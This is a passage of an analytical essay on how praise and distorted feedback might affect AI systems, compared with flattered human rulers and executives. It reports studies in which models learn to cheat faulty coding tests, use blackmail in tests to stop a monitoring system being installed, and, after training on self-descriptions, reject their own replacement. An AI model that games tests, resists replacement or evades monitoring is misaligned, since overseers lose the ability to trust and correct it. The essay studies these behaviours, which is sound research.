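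Only the difference between the rewards matters, so praise that raises every answer's reward equally reinforces nothing. It could still mislead the system about its results or raise its self-image. This is one of several ways to tell the routes apart:

| Test | False information | Reinforcement | Self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise every answer equally | Learner overestimates its results | No change | Learner heeds correction less |
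| Tell the learner that the praise is insincere | Error shrinks | Praised behaviour continues while the reward stays the same | Effect shrinks if the learner can discount the praise |
| Correct the learner on a subject nobody praised | Heeds correction as before | Heeds correction as before | Heeds correction less |

Reinforcement can also look like the self-image route. If users give higher ratings when a system stands by its answers, training will teach it to do so, whatever its estimate of its own ability. Reinforcement is unlikely to explain why the flattered chief executives stood firm, since their companies' poor results were not a reward for doing so.

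### How confidence weakens correction

A standard rule for updating an estimate shows how praise could have this effect:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (evidence − old estimate), where w = P / (P + R)

P is the learner's uncertainty about its own estimate and R is the noise in the new evidence, both measured as variances. If both are 1, the weight w is 0.5, and the learner corrects an error of 10 by 5 on average. If praise cuts P to 0.25, the weight falls to 0.2 and the learner corrects the same error by 2.

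Giving new evidence less weight is sensible if the learner really has become more accurate. If it hasn't, and the true variance of its estimate is still 1, its average squared error after the update will be 0.68 instead of 0.5. It will also recover more slowly, needing 16 equally noisy corrections to remove 80 per cent of an error on average with P at 0.25, compared with four with P at 1. This overconfidence slows learning but doesn't stop it, as long as people keep sending corrections.

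Praise could instead leave P unchanged and lead the learner to treat its critics as unreliable. Raising R from 1 to 4 for their reports also reduces the weight to 0.2, but the learner would still update on a clock reading. A developer can detect an understated P by comparing the learner's stated uncertainty with its actual errors, but measuring those errors requires an independent check.

### Can a model discount bad feedback?

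A learner has to use what it knows about a source to discount that source's report. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They asked it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it a fictional AI's answer and the chance that this answer was right, both of which the researchers set.

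The model switched to the adviser's answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher, so the source did affect its answers. But it also followed advice it should have ignored. In one version, the model could not see its first answer, and the adviser disagreed with it but was right only half the time, no better than chance. The model still switched in most cases where its initial confidence was below 77 per cent.

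A model may also struggle to judge its own performance from unreliable feedback. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that models could accurately report performance figures they were given, but had difficulty forming trustworthy assessments from experience. This suggests that developers should give a model its measured results rather than leave it to infer them from users' reactions.

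### Reward without a false belief

Developers use reinforcement in training, and a new reward used this way probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. An experiment on cheating shows that reinforcement can change a model even when nobody has misled it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B coding problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, and training rewarded it for passing. In one version, the prompt openly described this kind of cheating and called it acceptable, and the model still learned to cheat.

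The prompt did change what else the model learned. Models that learned to cheat without it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, including one where they could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor them. Models that had the prompt scored about the same on these tests as models that had never learned to cheat. A prompt warning that users' ratings favour flattery might similarly limit the wider effects of training on those ratings without preventing the flattery, though Jose and Stastny did not test this.

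### Does praise make a model more confident?

If praise raises a model's self-image, it should state more confidence after praise and less after criticism. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put short remarks before questions to three small open models. Some remarks were flattering ("You are a genius"), some insulted the model's previous work, and others were irrelevant, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The models then rated their confidence in their answers out of 10.

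| Remark before the question | Average stated confidence | Correlation with the model's internal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Praise raised confidence the most, but criticism raised it too. Praise raised it only 0.16 points more than irrelevant text did, so much of the increase came from adding any remark at all. The models' stated confidence also became a poorer guide to the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the praised models then resisted correction.

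Criticism does lower confidence in some settings. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that corrective feedback reduced the confidence models expressed in an experiment where they had to remember where word pairs had come from. The reduction was unrelated to whether individual answers were right. Feedback can evidently shift a model's general confidence without making it a better judge of its own answers. The self-image route requires this kind of shift, though in this experiment it was downwards.

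Kumaran and colleagues found something closer to unearned confidence. When Gemma could see its own first answer, it changed its mind 13.1 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent when it could not. Its confidence rose even when the adviser's answer was blank and so gave it no new evidence. Gemma was not simply copying the displayed answer, because when the researchers replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one in an easier task, it changed the displayed answer 74.5 per cent of the time.

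But the same model gave disagreement too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supportive advice moved it about the right amount. Suppose a learner is 80 per cent sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The learner should become about 63 per cent sure and keep its answer. If it moved 2.58 times as far, its confidence would fall below 40 per cent and it would switch. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. These models are old now, but they were more likely to give in to a critic than to ignore one, the opposite of what flattery seems to do to chief executives.

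### Changing how a model describes itself

A flattered executive hears compliments for years, so remarks in a prompt may be too brief to test the self-image route. Training can change a model's description of itself more thoroughly. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It trained models on first-person reactions that implied either a high or a low opinion of the speaker's competence, worth or connection to others, then compared the two versions of each model.

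Llama-3.1 models trained on low worth changed their answers after pushback 19 to 23 percentage points more often than those trained on high worth. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, two other small models, the difference was only about 1 percentage point. In all three, the low-worth versions stated confidence 1.4 to 2.5 points lower on a nine-point scale. A model can therefore state less confidence without becoming much more likely to change its answers.

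Low self-regard also had a drawback. Models trained on reactions that implied incompetence were 9 to 14 points more likely to stop after someone told them they were wrong. Because these figures compare high with low self-regard, they do not show whether high self-regard made the Llama models less likely to give way or low self-regard made them more likely to.

Other experiments show that a self-description can change a model's behaviour even when the new behaviour is never rewarded. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the process now running. They filtered out any statement that implied a preference or value judgement. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than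 the original models did. The training statements described what a model is, though, rather than how capable it is.

Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious. The model then expressed preferences absent from its training text, such as a wish for more autonomy. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes, however, that such models remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effects were weaker in two other models. Instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious produced much stronger shifts than training did, so a model's changed self-description may be closer to a role than to a settled view of itself.

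Evidence from Anthropic, which makes Claude, concerns character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained experimental models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail and the researchers had not changed any reward. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Some stories showed an AI managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, so a developer might use similar stories to describe an AI that accepts correction.

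The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the character.

Jose and Stastny found a wider gap between a model's stated views and how it learns. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that described cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers reflected this view even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse in the unrelated tests than models not trained on the documents. Another set of documents linked cheating to a habit of judging actions by their consequences, and that link did carry over into later training. The researchers suggest that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one.

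A model's answer to "How reliable are you?" is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to a correction. Training can give a model a self-description that affects its behavior, but these studies supplied the description directly and did not show that users' praise produces one.

### Does the self-image route need pride?

People have a motive to believe praise because it feels good. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, argues that human pride rests on a drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes other people's approval rewarding even when it is only imagined. Someone can therefore enjoy following a rule when nobody is watching, and come to want to be the kind of person who follows it.

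Byrnes argues that ordinary reinforcement would not produce pride in a machine. Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they see a robot follow a rule. Because the reward depends on what the person notices, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, and to be willing to deceive people. By this argument, a flattered robot would seek more praise (the reinforcement route) but take no pride in it.

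Language models are a harder case, because they learn from text by people who have the drive. Byrnes accepts that they behave to some extent as if they had it too, but takes no position on whether this behaviour would last as they become more powerful. He expects AI systems built mainly on reinforcement learning to lack the drive unless programmers add it, which nobody yet knows how to do. His account of the human drive is a hypothesis about the brain.

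Even if Byrnes is right, a learner without pride could become overconfident, because the updating rule requires only that it count praise as evidence of its own accuracy and lower P accordingly. But it would have no reason to cling to the praise, so it should raise P again if it saw good evidence that its admirers were insincere. A proud person might look for reasons to dismiss that evidence.

### Experiments that would separate the routes

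A developer could test all three routes with eight copies of one model, giving each copy a different combination of three conditions. Half the copies would receive accurate reports of how well their schedules worked, and the other half inflated ones. Half would receive extra reward for one kind of schedule, such as one with short appointments. Half would train on documents that describe the model as exceptionally reliable, and the other half on documents that describe it as ordinary.

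The developer would then measure each copy's estimate of waiting times, how often it chose short appointments, and how much it changed its answer when someone corrected it on an unrelated subject. Inflated reports should distort the estimates, and extra reward should make short appointments more common. The result would be most informative if a copy that received inflated reports, but no extra reward or flattering documents, became less responsive to correction on the unrelated subject. That would suggest that praise alone had changed its self-image.

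The corrections would have to include false ones. Suppose a model accepts 90 of 100 true corrections and 60 of 100 false ones before the praise, then 85 and 25 afterwards. It changes its answer much less often, but mostly because it has become harder to mislead. A second model that went from 90 and 60 to 55 and 55 would change its answer as often as the first does after praise, but it would no longer distinguish true corrections from false ones.

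Researchers have run parts of this design. Zhang and colleagues varied praise without any reward, but measured only confidence. Jose and Stastny rewarded the same cheating under different descriptions of it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* varied self-description and measured the response to pushback, but did not test whether praise would produce the same self-description. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, approval was itself the reward, so they could not vary approval and reward separately.

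None of these experiments varied all three conditions. A simpler experiment would train two copies of a model on the same conversations with the same rewards, except that one copy would see neutral thanks in place of the users' compliments. If the copy trained on compliments later gave less weight to true corrections on other subjects, neither the rewards nor false reports about those subjects could explain the difference.

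## Does the ruler's problem carry over to an AI that gains influence?

Suppose the clinic's AI system works well, and ten years later it runs appointments, staffing and supplies for every hospital in the region. It now gets feedback from thousands of staff instead of a dozen, so it might learn of faults sooner. But the hospitals have closed their old scheduling offices, and younger staff have never worked without the system.

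### Why feedback might get worse

Extra reports help only if people form them independently, and a popular AI can undo that independence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI and a group of users who all try to estimate the same quantity. The users take their own measurements, the AI learns from the users' beliefs, and they then learn from the AI. Each user treats the AI's answer as new evidence, even though it partly reflects that user's own belief. Users therefore count some evidence twice and become overconfident, the AI learns from their overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

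The outcome depends on the number of users (N − 1, if N includes the AI), the AI's trust in each user (λ₁) and each user's trust in the AI (λ₂). Trust of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and trust of 1 means taking it at face value. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group never settles on the truth if:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

In their simulations, such groups became confident of a false value. With 100 users and trust of 0.09 in each direction, the left side is 0.81 and the group finds the truth. With 200 users it is 1.62 and the group becomes confident of a false value, even though nobody has become more trusting or less honest. A developer could avoid this by halving the weight the AI gives each user's belief whenever the number of users doubles, so growth alone need not be harmful.

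As a system spreads, its users may also find it harder to leave. A company has more performative power over people who lack good alternatives. Dissatisfied users who can't leave can keep complaining, which helps the feedback signal, but the developer loses less by ignoring them.

Independent checks may disappear too. People who get good advice from an AI have less reason to work things out for themselves, and that work often produces knowledge that others can use. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) explains how losing this knowledge can make the AI's own recommendations less reliable, because they draw on it too. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model an economy in which this general knowledge eventually vanishes, but only if the AI's accuracy passes a threshold and people cut their own effort sharply in response.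 At the hospitals, staff might stop keeping their own records of waiting times because the system's estimates are usually right.

Paying people to check does not easily solve this. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, studied workers who review an AI's answers and earn more for accurate results. The better the AI, the less a worker gains by checking, because most answers will be right anyway. Suppose catching half of the AI's errors takes effort worth 12.5p per answer, and extra care becomes steadily more costly. In a simple version of the model, a firm would have to pay £5 per correct answer to get that effort if the AI were wrong 10 per cent of the time, and £50 if it were wrong 1 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues proved that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

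One proposed remedy is to plant errors. If the firm shows a wrong AI answer on one task in 20 and pays £10 for each planted error the worker corrects, the worker puts in the same effort and the bonuses average 25p a task, however accurate the AI is. The firm has to know the right answers to the planted tasks, and workers must not be able to tell which tasks are planted.

Finally, the developers may come to rely on the system themselves. Lambert notes that much of the supposedly human feedback in RLHF already comes from AI models. If a developer also used its model to sort users' complaints, those the model dismissed would not reach the developer, just as police in Guizhou kept letters from reaching Mao. The developer could still read a random sample of complaints without the model's help, but would have to keep enough staff who knew what to look for.

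### If the weights don't change

A ruler can become a little more deluded with every conversation, but conversations don't change a model whose weights are fixed, even if its users become completely dependent on it. Most deployed models still have fixed weights, which removes much of the immediate danger.

A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from users' flattery, but flattery can still shape the next version if the developer trains it on users' reactions. A system with memory can learn from flattery sooner. Fixed weights also prevent a model from learning from honest complaints, so its existing faults would remain if the developer never retrained it.

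The delay itself seems to be valuable. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who each start with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of people they listen to. An AI learns from the whole population's beliefs and passes its conclusion back to everyone. Its next output is:

a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t)

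Here a(t) is the AI's current output, m(t) is a weighted average of people's current beliefs, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old output remains. At ρ = 0.9, the AI's output moves a tenth of the way towards current beliefs at each step. At ρ = 0.1, it moves nine tenths of the way, so the AI mostly repeats beliefs it has just helped to shape.

The developer can choose how much weight to give each group of people, but does not know exactly who listens to whom or who relies on the AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues proved that some choices of weights reliably leave people better informed than they would be without the AI if it updates slowly enough, but essentially none do if it updates too fast. They also found that replacing several specialised systems, each learning from people who know its subject, with one general system makes learning worse on at least one subject. That would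 count against a single AI that took over from many smaller ones. But the model gives people no new evidence after the start, so it leaves out the main thing that corrects beliefs in practice.

### If the AI can look for itself

Mao could not measure the harvest himself, so he had to rely on reports from people who were afraid of him. An AI might not need such reports, because it could have direct access to the data. The hospital system could read the time of every arrival and treatment at every site and compare them within seconds, which no ruler has had the time or attention to do. Reported pollution jumped when China installed automatic monitors, which suggests how much bad news direct measurement can reveal. An influential AI would probably have access to more such measurements than a minor one, so its information could improve as its influence grew.

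This is the best reason to doubt that rulers are a good guide to AI. Where a log or a test measures what people want, the AI can have the independent check that Prendergast's boss lacks. But many goals have no such measure. The hospital system can record how long a patient waited, but not whether the patient felt able to mention an embarrassing symptom. It has to ask staff whether a new rota is fair, even though it can count how many resign. Measurements can also be accurate but misleading, as they were for the meat deliveries in Ryazan, and people can tamper with sensors.

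The system could therefore have good information about queues but poor information about fairness. Its success with queues might even make the problem worse if staff concluded that it must be right about the rota too.

### If users have nothing to fear

Fear caused much of the distortion in what people told Mao, since critics could be sent to labour camps. Users can insult a chatbot without being punished, and the company that reads their ratings usually has no power over their careers. Without that fear, people should be far more candid with an AI than they were with Mao.

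People can give distorted feedback without being afraid. Schroeder and colleagues' raters followed GPT-4's suggestions although GPT-4 could do nothing to them, and some users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were attached to it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found more extreme deference in *Who's in Charge?*, an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some users called the model "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Others consulted it before almost every action and became distressed at the thought of losing access. Such cases were rare, but these users would be poor judges of whether Claude's advice was good.

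Dependence on an AI need not have this effect. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, compares healthy reliance on AI to reliance on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. For reliance to be healthy, the source has to be reliable, and people's trust has to respond to whether it is. A patient who changes doctors after a bad diagnosis depends on doctors but still gives them useful feedback.

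Whether people fear an AI system also depends on how they use it. If an AI assigns a contractor's next job, the contractor has a reason to rate it kindly when the rating carries their name. Anonymous ratings would help with this, but not with attachment or anchoring.

### If only humans are corrupted by power

Humans may abuse power because doing so helped our ancestors leave more children. A chief who took extra food for his family would have had more surviving descendants than one who shared it equally, and we may have inherited his taste for power. An AI has no such ancestors. *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* therefore argues that power could not corrupt a Friendly AI, meaning one whose designers have succeeded in giving it good aims. The tendency to abuse power depends on particular circuits in the human brain, and nothing would make them appear in the AI's code.

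Even if this is entirely right, the feedback problem could remain. The boss in Prendergast's model is neither vain nor greedy, but the worker still distorts the report because of how the firm pays. A selfless official who received China's inflated harvest figures in 1958 might also have planted less grain the next year. The distortion comes from the people and incentives around the decision-maker, so replacing the decision-maker does not remove it.

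If Byrnes is right about pride, the objection weakens the self-image route. But the argument assumes the designers have already given the AI good aims. Today's developers try to do this partly by training on human feedback, so distorted feedback could cause them to fail.

### Rulers with an honest adviser

Seth Herd argued in 2026 that power might improve people if it were secure enough. His argument concerns humans who control an obedient superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), not an AI that holds power. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that circumstances shape how they behave and, over time, their character. Past rulers lived in bad circumstances, with rivals who might kill them, a need for their subjects' labour, and advisers who had reason to lie. He cites the meat campaign in Ryazan as an example of how much suffering came from ignorance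 rather than cruelty.

A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get a true answer to any question. Herd expects most such rulers to become better people over decades of safety, criticism and honest advice. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, but stresses that these figures are guesses. He would rather nobody built such an AI until people understand it better.

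The opposing essay, published together with a shorter version of Herd's, draws the opposite lesson from history, that rulers usually treat people worse when the difference in power is greater. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, so his character alone cannot explain the difference. Rulers can also mistreat people whose labour they don't need, as the early United States did with Native Americans. This weakens a reply Herd might make, that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence could get without forced labour. The essay also argues that the honest adviser would probably never be appointed, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and would now want a yes-man AI.

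The evidence from earlier rulers is mixed on this last point. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler who fears no plots can risk having a competent adviser, which supports Herd. But in 1959, when Mao was more dominant than ever, he purged the defence minister who told him the truth. Herd accepts that a ruler might order the AI to flatter, but thinks most would be reluctant because they would remember giving the order.

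Anthropic points out that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. Replacing those people would also deprive a ruler of information that doesn't come through advisers. When soldiers or officials refuse an order, they obstruct the ruler, but they also reveal what advisers may have hidden. A ruler who no longer needed them might never find out that they objected.

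Herd accepts that current models flatter their users, but thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to do so by accident, because planning and inventing at that level require telling truth from imagination. If he is right, it should also recognise that its users' praise is biased and allow for that. It might design its own checks, for example by asking staff to estimate a waiting time before they see its figure.

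But intelligence doesn't make up for evidence that nobody has collected. At the clinic, honest reports of a large saving and flattering reports of a small one could produce the same figures. A more intelligent system would be more aware of its uncertainty, but it still couldn't tell how large the saving was. Praise used as a reward in training would also still affect the system, even if the system saw through it. Herd's claim covers flattery that an AI gives without knowing it, so it doesn't rule out an AI that knows the truth and has learned to say something else.

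### The cases compared

The table sets the human cases beside two existing AI systems and the imagined hospital system.

| Learner | Who depends on it | Does the truth arrive later? | Can they leave? | Does it keep updating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao, 1958–60 | Officials, for their careers and safety | Yes, after millions had died | Hardly | Yes, but he punished people who corrected him |
| Chief executive | Employees, for pay; others, for favours | Yes, often after years | Usually, at some cost | Yes, but less if overconfident |
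| Airline captain | The crew, for their lives | Yes, sometimes within minutes | Not during the flight | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Some users, for work or company | Sometimes, but rarely in time to affect a rating | Yes, though some were attached to it | Only when OpenAI retrained it |
| Composer | Programmers, for code | Quickly for crashes, slowly for hidden faults | Yes, to a competitor | As often as every five hours in 2026 |
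| Regional hospital system (imagined) | Staff and patients | Quickly for queues, perhaps never for fairness | Hardly | The developer decides |

Composer learns faster than any of the others, but its users can leave and many of its mistakes come to light quickly. The hospital system's users could not leave, and its mistakes on some goals might never come to light. If its developer also retrained it every few hours on staff ratings, it would lose the protection of slow updating. Airline crews have stayed quiet about a captain's mistake even when it would kill them within minutes, so it is risky to rely on any single safeguard.

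### Is there direct evidence?

There is no direct evidence that feedback to an AI gets worse as its influence grows, because no published study has followed an AI system as it spread and compared people's feedback with an independent check at each stage. To run such a test, a health service could introduce a system to hospitals in random order and have observers time the queues. It could then see whether the waiting times staff reported to the system moved further from the observers' figures the longer a hospital had relied on it.

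The closest study is by Sharma and colleagues, who looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. The most common severe risk was false belief, which they found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

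Users rated conversations well below average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This would be expected if feedback corrects a model only after the user learns the truth. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers.

The share of risky conversations in the rated data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, while AI use was growing, but stayed below 10 per cent. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

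Another possibility is that better models give people fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 500 complaints about plain mistakes and 20 ratings of risky conversations. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the share from risky conversations rises from 2 to 3.3 per cent. A developer training on these ratings would then give relatively more weight to the conversations that users rate least reliably, even though no user had become more dependent.

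Qiu and colleagues looked for a feedback loop in 837,989 conversations between people and ChatGPT models, held through another website. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when a newer GPT version replaced an older one. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence. Variety can also fall because people learn the truth and come to agree, so less variety does not necessarily mean less accuracy.
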